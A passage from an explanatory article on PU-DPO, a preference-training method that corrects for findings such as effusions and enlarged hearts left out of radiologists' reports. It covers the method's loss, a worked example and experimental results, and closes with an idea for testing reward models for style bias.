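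| Enlarged heart (cardiomegaly) | 14 of 32 (44%) | 14 of 195 (7%) |

These counts include a finding if either reviewer thought it was at least probably present. A stricter rule would probably produce fewer omissions.

Their method, PU-DPO, builds each pair from one report written by the model, instead of pairing that report with a radiologist's. A second language model edits the report into two versions, one that mentions a particular finding and one that omits it. The two versions share most of their wording, so the comparison is mainly about the finding. Let P(x) be the probability, according to the model being trained, that the version with the finding is better for image x. Ordinary DPO pushes P up if the radiologist's report mentions the finding and down if it doesn't. PU-DPO instead minimizes the PU risk without its floor. The positives are the images whose radiologist's reports mention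 the finding, the unlabeled data are all the images, and the prior is the share of images that show the finding. The loss is −log P for a positive and −log(1 − P) for a negative.

Suppose that reports omit 30% of effusions at random and that a certain kind of shadow is an effusion 60% of the time. Then 42% of the reports on such images mention an effusion. Ordinary DPO moves P toward 0.42, so the model leaves the finding out, whereas the corrected loss moves P toward 0.6, so the model mentions it.

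Kobayashi and colleagues first tested this on images with known findings, removing 10%, 20% or 30% of the mentions of those findings at random. They gave PU-DPO the true prior of 0.5. Ordinary DPO detected fewer true findings as the omissions increased. PU-DPO still detected about 76% to 77% of them when 30% of the mentions were removed, with a similar rate of false alarms. A version of DPO designed for noisy preferences also missed many findings, because it gives less weight to pairs with unusually high loss, and omitted findings do not necessarily produce high loss.

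This test was designed to satisfy SCAR. For real reports, PU-DPO assumes SCAR separately within each of seven subtypes, such as a small effusion on the left side, so the chance of a mention may differ between subtypes but not within one. On 500 images for which five radiologists had voted on the findings, PU-DPO recovered more omitted findings than ordinary DPO overall, but not for enlarged hearts. For that finding, a statistical test showed that the images with a mention differed from those with an omission, so SCAR did not hold. The test found no such difference for the other two findings. Enlarged hearts also had the highest omission rate in the earlier review.

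Kobayashi and colleagues caution that 500 images are too few to establish consistent gains. On much larger test sets, PU-DPO raised F1 scores for all three findings, mostly by detecting more of them, though some models also raised more false alarms. The labels for these test sets came from the original reports, so they contain few examples of the findings that radiologists tend to leave out. The result also depends on the estimated prior, which sets how readily the model mentions a finding. When some findings are missing from the reports, an estimate that is too low is the safer error, but it reduces the benefit.

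Edited pairs could also test for style bias. An editor model could rewrite a correct answer as a list, a single sentence and a long explanation without changing its content, and a person could confirm that all three are acceptable. An engineer could then compare their rewards under a discriminator such as PARED's or VARL's. Any consistent differences would come from the presentation alone.
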